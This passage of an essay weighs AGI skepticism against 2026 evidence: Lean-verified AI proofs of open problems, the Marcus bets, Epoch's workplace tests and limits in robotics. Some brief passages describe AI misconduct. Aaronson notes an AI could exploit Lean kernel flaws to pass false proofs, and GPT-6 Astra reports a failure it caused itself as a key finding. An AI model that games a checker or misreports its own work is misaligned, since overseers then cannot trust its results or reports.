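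Few skeptics publish their probabilities, so after an event it is easy to assume they thought it nearly impossible. The 2022 tournament avoids this problem because both the superforecasters and the AI experts recorded their probabilities. After the Olympiad gold, someone who had trusted the two groups equally on such questions should have favoured the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly 4 to 1.

### Remembering the hits

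A list of failed predictions proves little unless it comes with the successful ones. If perfectly calibrated forecasters give each of 200 events a 5% probability, about ten of the events will happen. A critic who quotes only those ten can make the forecasters look foolish. Enthusiasts do this with failed claims that machines would "never" do something, and skeptics do it with failed predictions by Simon and Musk.

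Experts' expectations can be compared with events more reliably when the questions are fixed in advance and all of them are scored. Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament did this, so their results are more informative than a collection of embarrassing quotations. Benaich's report also scores its own predictions every year. Lee reports that of the ten from the previous year, two came true, five came partly true and three failed. Benaich's report counts a prediction with several conditions as correct only if all of them are met. Its forecast of AGI in 2027 has no conditions, so scoring it will first require choosing a definition of AGI.

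### Moving the goalposts

Researchers have long complained that people stop regarding an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, a habit known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up around 1970: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Turing had noticed the same habit in his critics earlier.

The complaint is sometimes fair, but people can also have good reasons to revise a test. Many researchers once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess at the highest level, and Hofstadter predicted this in 1979. Deep Blue then won by examining some 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing but play chess. The sensible conclusion was that chess requires less general intelligence than people had thought. The Winograd questions about common sense also turned out to be a weak test.

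A critic who drops a test after a machine passes it needs a reason based on how the machine succeeded. Deep Blue, for example, played chess with a method that obviously couldn't be extended to conversation. Such a reason is much harder to find when the same model also translates, writes software and plays unfamiliar games. Without one, dropping the test makes the critic's claim impossible to refute.

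Optimists also change their criteria after the fact. They can declare AGI achieved by choosing an easier definition, or defend a failed forecast by narrowing what it meant. Hinton did the latter when he explained that he had meant only image analysis, though he admitted that he had said more than that.

### Why Hinton changed his mind

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer believed this. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years.

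Part of the reason was that Google's PaLM could explain why a joke is funny, which he had long regarded as a sign of real understanding. He had chosen this test beforehand, so PaLM's success was the kind of surprise that ought to change someone's mind.

The other reasons came from comparing neural networks with brains. Hinton had spent years trying to make computers learn more like the brain, because he assumed this would work better. But GPT-4 knew far more facts than any person, even though the largest language models then had perhaps a trillion parameters and a human brain has about 100 trillion connections. He concluded that gradient descent might be a better learning method than the brain's.

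He was also impressed by how easily digital models share what they learn. A thousand copies of a network can each process a different million documents and then average the changes to their parameters, so every copy benefits from all one billion documents. People have to pass on knowledge in sentences, which carry far less information.

The argument about sharing is strong and doesn't depend on any particular benchmark. The comparison of connections is weaker. GPT-4 stored a lot of knowledge per parameter, but it needed thousands of times more text than a person reads in a lifetime, so it would still do badly on Chollet's measure of intelligence.

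Hinton's reputation adds little to these reasons. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him and saw the same models, still thinks LLMs are the wrong route to human-level AI. Hinton said he held his new estimate "without much confidence", which was sensible because he had wrongly predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within five years.

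## The mathematical results of 2026 as a test

Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test because skeptics and their critics expect different results on them. If a language model mostly repeats and rearranges its training text, it should do well on textbook exercises and fail on problems that no one has solved.

### What a computer-checked proof rules out

A solution to an open problem can't be in the training data unless someone published it and it went unnoticed. That is very unlikely when thousands of mathematicians have tried to solve the problem.

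Mistakes in a long proof can also go unnoticed for years. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, largely removes this risk. Every step has to follow from the axioms, definitions or earlier steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that it does.

Lean can't check whether a theorem is the one mathematicians had in mind. For example, if a file defined the function in the Riemann hypothesis as the constant 1, the hypothesis would be trivially true because the function would have no zeros. So people still have to read the statement and its definitions, but these are usually short even when the proof is millions of lines long.

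### From May to October

The first result concerned a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the conjecture. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this was the first time an LLM had resolved even a "somewhat famous" problem.

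Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that move points using only addition and multiplication. It says that if such a map stretches space by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another map of the same kind can undo it. Refuting it requires a map that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place. Such a map is hard to find, but anyone with algebra software can check it.

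The Riemann hypothesis is harder to state. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s above 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where the function equals zero lie on the vertical line with real part ½. The positions of these points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

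In August Anthropic reported that it had asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. The model failed, but its attempt produced a different result as an "unintended byproduct". Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. Even 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros and a vanishingly small share could still lie elsewhere. Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* went further, calling the problem "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

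In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. OpenAI's model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes "blow up", meaning that the fluid speed they predict becomes infinite. Lean certified the proof. Scientific American also reports a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning which method he and Alpöge had been using on a related one, and OpenAI denied it. If he is right, people influenced the choice of method, though they had been using LLMs as well.

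On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. It said it had fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), which examined the release four days later, very roughly estimates the computing cost per result at $100 to $1,000.

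The model had attempted about 4,000 problems and made no publishable progress on roughly nine in ten. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. It published its prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't easily judge how much help the model received.

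The most surprising manuscript proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. It was 199 pages long, came with a Lean proof and, unlike most of the release, needed more than OpenAI's standard procedure. The full hypothesis is much stronger. There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24, and, ignoring constants and logarithms, the October result limits the error in predicting that number to around 10^21, while the full hypothesis would limit it to around 10^12. Even so, one mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) had considered the weaker result "complete science fiction".

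### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation to related functions. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from the letter in which Alpöge described how they did it.

The starting point was a known argument for a simpler version of the problem, in which one counts the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. In the 1960s Sergei Stepanov found a way to limit this count. He constructed a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and not just once but many times over, as x³ is three times over at x = 0. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If it vanishes m times at each of N points, then

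N × m ≤ d, so N ≤ d / m.

If a polynomial of degree 1,000 vanishes ten times at every solution, there are therefore at most 100 solutions. Doing something similar for the primes is difficult because repeated zeros depend on differentiation, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge wrote that he had the idea of combining two quite different techniques that worked together in a toy version of the problem, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real one. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His main example is Claude's proposal to replace the repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would take the place of one repetition, and a sum over numbers up to X would need about √X lifts. He expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out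 of their chairs".

The letter's timeline starts with a result in Stepanov's style that OpenAI announced on 6 October, and ends on 16 November. So the decisive work took about six weeks, although Alpöge and Claude had been working together for months. Alpöge works for Anthropic, and he gave the only account of who contributed what.

Nobody has to take his word for the proof itself, which he released as about 17 million lines of Lean. Aaronson noted that day that bugs in Lean's kernel had in the past allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could probably exploit the system's remaining flaws. He saw no sign that this had happened. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later, the people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics expressed "full confidence" in the proof. They had confirmed four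 things:

- The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of the library, Mathlib, and experts had examined it carefully.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people had reported.
- The theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent programs compared them.
- The proof is valid according to several checkers in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

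The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files passed and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Alpöge had said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he later called that figure a joke. The text is about 60,000 pages. Alpöge also guessed that most of it was unnecessary, and he seems to have been right. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It passed the same kinds of check.

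### Did AI pick off the easy problems?

A few spectacular proofs could be misleading if AI had succeeded only on problems that happened to suit it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) examined this by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. People who relied heavily on AI solved some of the 32.

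How often papers mention a problem shows how famous it is, not how hard it is. But many people have usually tried and failed to solve a famous problem, and djbinder chose the ranking without considering what AI is good at.

The count is also evidence against the popular explanation that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. That would make its success less impressive, because a computer can sometimes find a counterexample by trying enough cases. The explanation fits the unit distance and Jacobian results, but not most of the later ones. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share in OpenAI's October release, 78 out of 372.

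Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and his 940-page draft became public on the same day as Alpöge's. It takes a different approach and, by his own account, is far from ready. If he completes it, the problem may have been closer to being solved than people thought, which would make the AI proof a little less surprising.

### Deep Blue with a better vocabulary?

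In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing". He also compared it to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, a feat of brute force that led to little else. Häggström points out that in 2024 Marcus had criticised an OpenAI employee for suggesting that AI might one day solve the hypothesis. A mistaken forecast doesn't make his three present arguments wrong, though.

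One objection is that AI didn't find the proof alone. Marcus thinks that current AI could not have found it without an exceptional mathematician's guidance, and that an AGI would not have needed that guidance. Claude failed when Anthropic asked it to try the hypothesis in August, which is some evidence for the first claim. But the October results are evidence against it, because a company that gives a model some 4,000 problems, at about three hours of computing per result, can hardly be giving each one months of expert attention. The second claim sets too high a standard, since human mathematicians collaborate all the time and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. However, Alpöge seems to have made the most important strategic choice, which two ideas to combine, and that does count against Claude.

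Marcus also gives credit to Lean and to Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that hundreds of people wrote over many years. Lean made the result possible in its present form, because no one would have trusted 17 million unchecked lines. But Lean checks arguments and fills in small steps, so the idea of using a chain of theta lifts didn't come from it. Mathlib served the same purpose as a human mathematician's textbooks and journals, and relying on those doesn't make a mathematician's work less impressive.

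His third argument, that success in mathematics may not carry over to medicine or business, is the strongest, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with Deep Blue. That comparison is poor because Deep Blue's method worked only for chess. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far too long to find by trying possibilities one by one, and Claude is a language model whose released versions also write software and answer everyday questions.

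In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) prefers to compare the proof to Move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Commentators first took the move for a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. This comparison better reflects the proof's creativity, but it doesn't show generality, because AlphaGo could only play Go.

### A proof that nobody understands

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof gives mathematicians a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, because in principle they can check it themselves. For most of history, this meant that a proof had to be something people could understand and pass on. AI has produced proofs that people can neither understand nor pass on.

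Nobody understands this one yet. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has been writing a guide with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November the guide had reached 265 pages, but it still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements that it did not prove outright.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) go further and call OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution". Nearly fifty years ago, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. This process depends on scarce human attention, which hundreds of unreadable manuscripts could overwhelm.

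These critics have not changed the test after a machine passed it, though critics of AI often do. DeMillo and Lipton took their position in 1979. In April, before any of the year's famous results, *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quoted Bill Thurston's remark that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

But their argument is about what mathematics is for, while the AGI debate is about what machines can do. A proof that no one can read may add little to human knowledge and still be very good evidence of ability. Mathematicians have also accepted a proof like this from humans before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 arrangements that no person could reasonably check by hand. Some mathematicians found this unsatisfying, but hardly anyone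 now doubts the theorem.

The complaint is right that AI has not yet done well at other parts of a mathematician's work, such as explaining results, simplifying them and deciding which ones matter. Terence Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, says the most valuable part is when a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". AI has made a start, since Claude helped cut the Lean code to a tiny fraction of its length, though a shorter proof is not necessarily a clearer one. The complaint would lose most of its relevance to AGI if a model wrote an account of the Riemann proof that specialists could learn the main ideas from.

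### Solving problems without opening new fields

Some people accept that AI can answer mathematicians' questions but doubt that it can create new mathematics. Marcus wrote that, as far as he had heard, the Riemann proof had not introduced any new techniques or concepts.

That would be odd if mathematicians had been right about the problem. In March Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people prize such problems because a solution would require either "a new type of mathematics" or a new connection between existing areas. Since a solution now exists, either it contains one of these or solving the problem took less than he thought. Alpöge describes the solution as bringing together ideas from separate parts of number theory, which sounds like a new connection. Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell.

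Experts have had longer to digest the October proof about zeros above 7/8. Leech and colleagues quote a verdict of "nothing much" on its originality. The paper develops a new sieve, a tool for sorting numbers by their factors, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said no one had imagined proving so strong a result without also proving the full hypothesis. So AI may have found that existing methods were much closer to each other than people had thought.

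As far as anyone can tell, no AI result of 2026 has founded a field, though it usually takes years to find out. But very few human mathematicians found a field either, and an AI that matched a capable mathematician in everything else would meet the usual definitions of AGI. Capable mathematicians do regularly notice a worthwhile question while working on another. Claude's August result is a modest example. Anthropic had asked for the whole hypothesis, and Claude produced a useful theorem about something slightly different and offered to write it up as a paper.

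### Does success with checkable problems carry over?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for over two decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, drew the boldest conclusion from the Riemann proof. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. He also thought the choice of problem mattered. The problems AI had solved earlier might have been ones that happened to be easy for it, but people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. For example, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in 2024 that an AI able to prove it "is not one I'd want to meet".

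Häggström agrees. He argues that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research, and he expects that within months AI will be good enough at this research to start a spiral of self-improvement.

Marcus and Yudkowsky disagree less than their tone suggests. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help more with mathematics than with other subjects. Yudkowsky limits his claim to things that one can definitely test. Both therefore think that progress depends on being able to check results, but they differ over how much important work can be checked.

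The check also has to be quick and cheap, because a model may need a huge number of attempts during training. Lean can check a small lemma in seconds. Software tests also give clear results, as do attempted attacks in computer security, which Häggström adds to the list. AI research fits less well. A model's loss is a definite number, but a single large training run can take months and cost a great deal of money. Researchers can test an idea on small models first, though what works there sometimes fails at full size. Häggström's inference is therefore quite plausible for better code and small experiments, but less so for decisions about the largest runs.

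Skills that a model learned with a checker might also persist without one. The October release offers some evidence on this, because 58% of its results had no complete Lean certificate. According to Aaronson, by 20 November mathematicians had been forced to retract several AI results without certificates, but none with them. The uncertified proofs are therefore less reliable, but evidently not worthless, or there would have been far more retractions. However, proving things without a checker is still fairly similar to proving them with one, since even an informal proof is either right or wrong, and experts can usually agree which.

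Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn as saying that solving the Riemann hypothesis "doesn't help you negotiate a contract better". The theorem itself obviously doesn't, but the training behind it might. Learning to follow a long argument, notice a mistake and try another approach might help with many kinds of work. Williams allows that it might not, and that AI could go on solving the hardest mathematical problems while struggling to plan a wedding. More theorems won't settle this, because both sides now expect them. Settling it will take tests on work such as negotiation, where nobody can look up or compute the right answer.

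### Which skeptical arguments suffer

The results contradict the claim that a language model can only recombine its training text, if that means stitching together passages it has seen, because no passage contained these proofs. The model does often recombine ideas, as a defender of the claim might reply. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, has a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. He found it in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". But Sauer says that mathematicians also work by applying a few tricks over and over. If recombination includes seeing where an old idea solves a new problem, it is a large part of what people mean by mathematical talent, so saying that AI "only" recombines is now a weak objection.

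The claim that these systems can't sustain a long chain of reasoning also suffers badly, though here it matters what the system includes. The Riemann proof depends on 1,484,729 separate definitions and theorems, some of them from Mathlib. As with the Tower of Hanoi, even rare errors add up. At 99.9% accuracy, a model's chance of getting them all right at the first attempt would be

0.999^1,484,729 ≈ 10^−645

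which is zero for all practical purposes. Lean makes the task possible by catching each mistake, so that the model can repair one piece without disturbing the rest. The results therefore show that a model with a checker can reason at enormous length, but not that a model can do so unaided. People can't do it unaided either, which is why mathematicians use paper and ask colleagues to look for errors.

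The mathematical results weaken the impossibility claim only a little, because Landgrebe and Smith can still reply that mathematics has fixed rules and the rest of life doesn't. The results don't affect arguments from Gödel's theorem at all, because those arguments concern truths that a formal system can't prove, and the Riemann hypothesis turned out to be provable in Lean's system.

The mathematical results of 2026 do not affect arguments about experience and the body. Searle assumed from the start that the machine would answer perfectly, so more correct answers do not weaken his argument. Someone who thinks that intelligence requires growing up in a culture and handling physical things had no reason to expect a computer to fail at number theory.

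## The skeptics' own tests, and what AI still cannot do

Whether success in mathematics carries over to other work is a matter for other tests, and Marcus proposed some long before the Riemann proof. In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 that he was wrong. With the computer scientist Ernest Davis, he had drawn up five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029:

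- "watch a movie and tell you accurately what is going on", including the characters' conflicts and motivations
- "read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflicts, motivations", going beyond the literal text
- "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen"
- "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description in ordinary language or by talking to a non-expert, without just gluing existing libraries together
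- "take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature written in natural language" and put them into "a symbolic form suitable for symbolic verification"

Musk would win if AI could do at least three. Marcus later clarified that a single system had to do all three, because three separate programs would not be general. Within a week, other people had raised the stakes to $500,000, but Musk had not replied.

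Marcus arranged the tasks from the easiest for most people to those that need the most expertise. AI managed the last one first.

### Putting human proofs into Lean

A proof written for people skips obvious steps and relies on centuries of earlier work. To formalise it, someone has to supply every step and any of that earlier work that nobody has formalised yet.

Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much work this can take. It states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long, and when a group led by Kevin Buzzard began formalising the theorem in 2024, they expected it to take years. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents formalised it in 11 days. Anthropic reports that they wrote 13 million lines of Lean, over five times as many as Mathlib contains, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. A researcher, Tianyi Peng,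 occasionally told them what to work on next. According to the project's technical report, people wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. The agents succeeded after Peng's team moved them to a platform that tracked which theorems depended on which. The model could do the mathematics, but it needed people to organise its memory. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, then repeated the task in 30 hours. The first proof was already public, so the second run may have been easier.

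The company Axiom Math took on a bigger project, the classification of finite simple groups. A group, in mathematics, is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the proof that mathematicians' list of them is complete took up roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work uncovered 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, explains that one published argument had a flaw, so the Lean proof uses a different argument there.

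Two famous theorems are not "arbitrary proofs". Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026) is better evidence about arbitrary proofs, because it covers an entire 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, including the parts nobody would choose for a demonstration.

Davis has since made the test more precise. The AI gets 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, which mostly rely on results already in the formal libraries, and has to formalise all 20. This is stricter than it sounds. A system that succeeds with 95% of papers would pass only about a third of the time:

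0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

At 99% per paper, the chance of succeeding on all 20 rises to 82%. Anthropic and Axiom picked their own targets, so they haven't shown that a system would get 20 out of 20. But they also built a lot of missing background theory, which Davis's version mostly doesn't require of the AI. The 2022 prediction has failed in substance, three years before its deadline.

The formalisers have other worries. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-written Lean needs testing before anyone relies on it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems" but fear that a rush to formalise everything could do lasting damage. They accept that AI has this ability and worry about how people use it.

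### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

In December 2024 Marcus offered a second bet, and this time Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October, accepted. They list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. They left out physical work. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to each task, using around $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's time, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

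If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to charity, while Marcus would give only $2,000. Someone who cared only about the money would need to be about 91% sure of winning to accept Brundage's side:

p × 2,000 = (1 − p) × 20,000, so p = 10/11 ≈ 0.91

Forecasters were much less confident in Brundage, giving him a 17% chance in January 2025 on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

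The table gives provisional verdicts and adds the cooking task from the 2022 list. "Open" marks tasks whose verdict depends almost entirely on the standard the judges apply.

| Task | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| See a new film, "follow plot twists and know when to laugh", and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Open |
| Read new novels and "reliably answer questions" that go beyond the literal text | Open |
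| "Write engaging brief biographies and obituaries" of *New York Times* quality, without obvious hallucinations | Open |
| "Learn and master the basics of almost any new video game" in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Disputed |
| "Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without hallucinating any cases" | Open |
| "Reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines", as in 2022 | Disputed |
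| "Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction", with little or no human involvement | Open |
| "Write Oscar-caliber screenplays", on the same condition | Open |
| "Come up with paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries", on the same condition | Disputed |
| Formalise "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" | Met in substance |
| "Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen" (2022 list only) | Unmet |

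After the proofs, AI's strongest case is video games. GPT-6 Astra mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. But that game has been out for years, and players have written a lot about it. The games in both cases are also more or less turn-based, while "almost any new video game" includes games that need fast reactions in three dimensions.

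Length is no longer the obstacle for code, since the Fermat proof is itself a 13-million-line program. But a Lean file contains an exact statement of what it has to prove, while Marcus's task starts from an ordinary description, possibly by someone who can't program. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) is closer to Marcus's task. The company licensed private code from businesses and set ten tasks of the kind their engineers do, such as getting billing or taxes right. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest at 38.8%, or 31 of 80 attempts, with eight attempts per task. Ten tasks is a small sample, and changing someone else's system is a different job from writing a new one, but 39% is still far from "reliably". Brundage could object that human programmers also rarely write 10,000 lines without a bug.

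The mathematics alone doesn't settle whether AI has passed the task about discoveries. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result would probably earn a human a major prize, but judges might not call it paradigm-shifting. The Riemann proof had Alpöge's guidance, so it fails the condition about human involvement. Outside mathematics, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether leading models could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the leading models' best attempts achieved only 15% of the improvement that the human method gave. But this compares AI with a single paper that was good enough to be worth copying, so an average researcher might also have fallen short.

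Test results on novels show how much the word "reliably" matters. In 2024 Marzena Karpinska and colleagues gave models pairs of statements about recent novels, one true and one false, and counted a pair as correct only if the model judged both statements correctly. The best model, GPT-4o, got 56% of the pairs right, compared with 97% for people who had read the books. Models have improved a lot since then, but a judge would still have to decide whether, say, 90% counts as reliable.

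Brundage's bet is harder to win than the phrase "strong evidence" of generality suggests. If AI fails at the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, it can pass at most seven of the ten tasks, which is too few for him to win. He therefore needs AI to equal the world's best people in at least one of these three areas. He could easily lose even if AI matched capable humans at most cognitive tasks. A win would be very good evidence of AGI, much stronger than the evidence a loss would give against it.

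### Doing the work of a research group

Epoch AI tried a more ordinary test, which was whether AI could do Epoch's own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks that Epoch does regularly, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. For each task, the staff had a list of what they would expect from an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of these requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

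The mistakes are more informative than the average. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as a key finding about what the models could do. In another task, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a chart crammed with information, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. Neither failure came from a lack of technical skill. Astra evidently knew how to run an experiment but didn't check whether it had caused the strange result itself.

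A second round followed in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

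AI failed all 11 tasks partly because of how Epoch chose them. Before the October results, Epoch had removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops the tasks that AI has mastered, AI will always fail the ones that remain. A fairer summary is that AI had taken over one of Epoch's regular tasks and was some way from taking over the other 11.

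Other tests of professional work also produce low scores. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested models in 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, and the best model scored 12%. But they wanted a test at the frontier of what AI can do, which gave them good reason to choose hard tasks, so a low score doesn't mean that a typical lawyer or engineer would do better. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, but found it bad at software engineering.

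Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, is more impressed. He asks whether an AI is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer, and thinks Fable 5.2 almost is. He admits this standard leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most actual jobs. He also thinks the remaining gaps are now harder to describe because they are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". Epoch's findings fit that description well.

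### Clocks and computer screens

AI models still made some simple errors in the spring. Stanford's AI Index 2026, a yearly survey of the field, reported that the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The best model in September 2025 scored 13%. Later models may well have improved further, so 50.1% may not be the current limit.

The same survey reported much faster progress in using computers. On OSWorld, where an AI does tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting by looking at the screen and clicking, success had risen from about 12% to 66%, not far below the human level of roughly 72%. A harder version, OSWorld 2.0, has replaced it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on the new version, at around 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor. An assistant that fails more than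 a quarter of the time still needs someone to check its work, which reduces the benefit.

### Kitchens and roads

LeCun often asks why, if AI is so clever, no household robot can yet clear a table as a ten-year-old can, and no car can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, as a teenager can. One of these complaints has held up better than the other.

Robots still have not passed the skeptics' test of working as a competent cook in a stranger's kitchen. According to the AI Index, robots succeeded at nearly 90% of the tasks in a standard simulation but only about 12% of realistic household tasks. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 household robot, and planned to have human operators guide it remotely through chores it had not learned.

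Cars can now drive themselves, but they didn't learn the way a teenager does. In February 2026 Waymo reported over 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, up from 250,000 the previous spring. Waymo relied on years of driving data, detailed maps and extensive simulation. So LeCun is right that these cars learn inefficiently, though that matters little to passengers.

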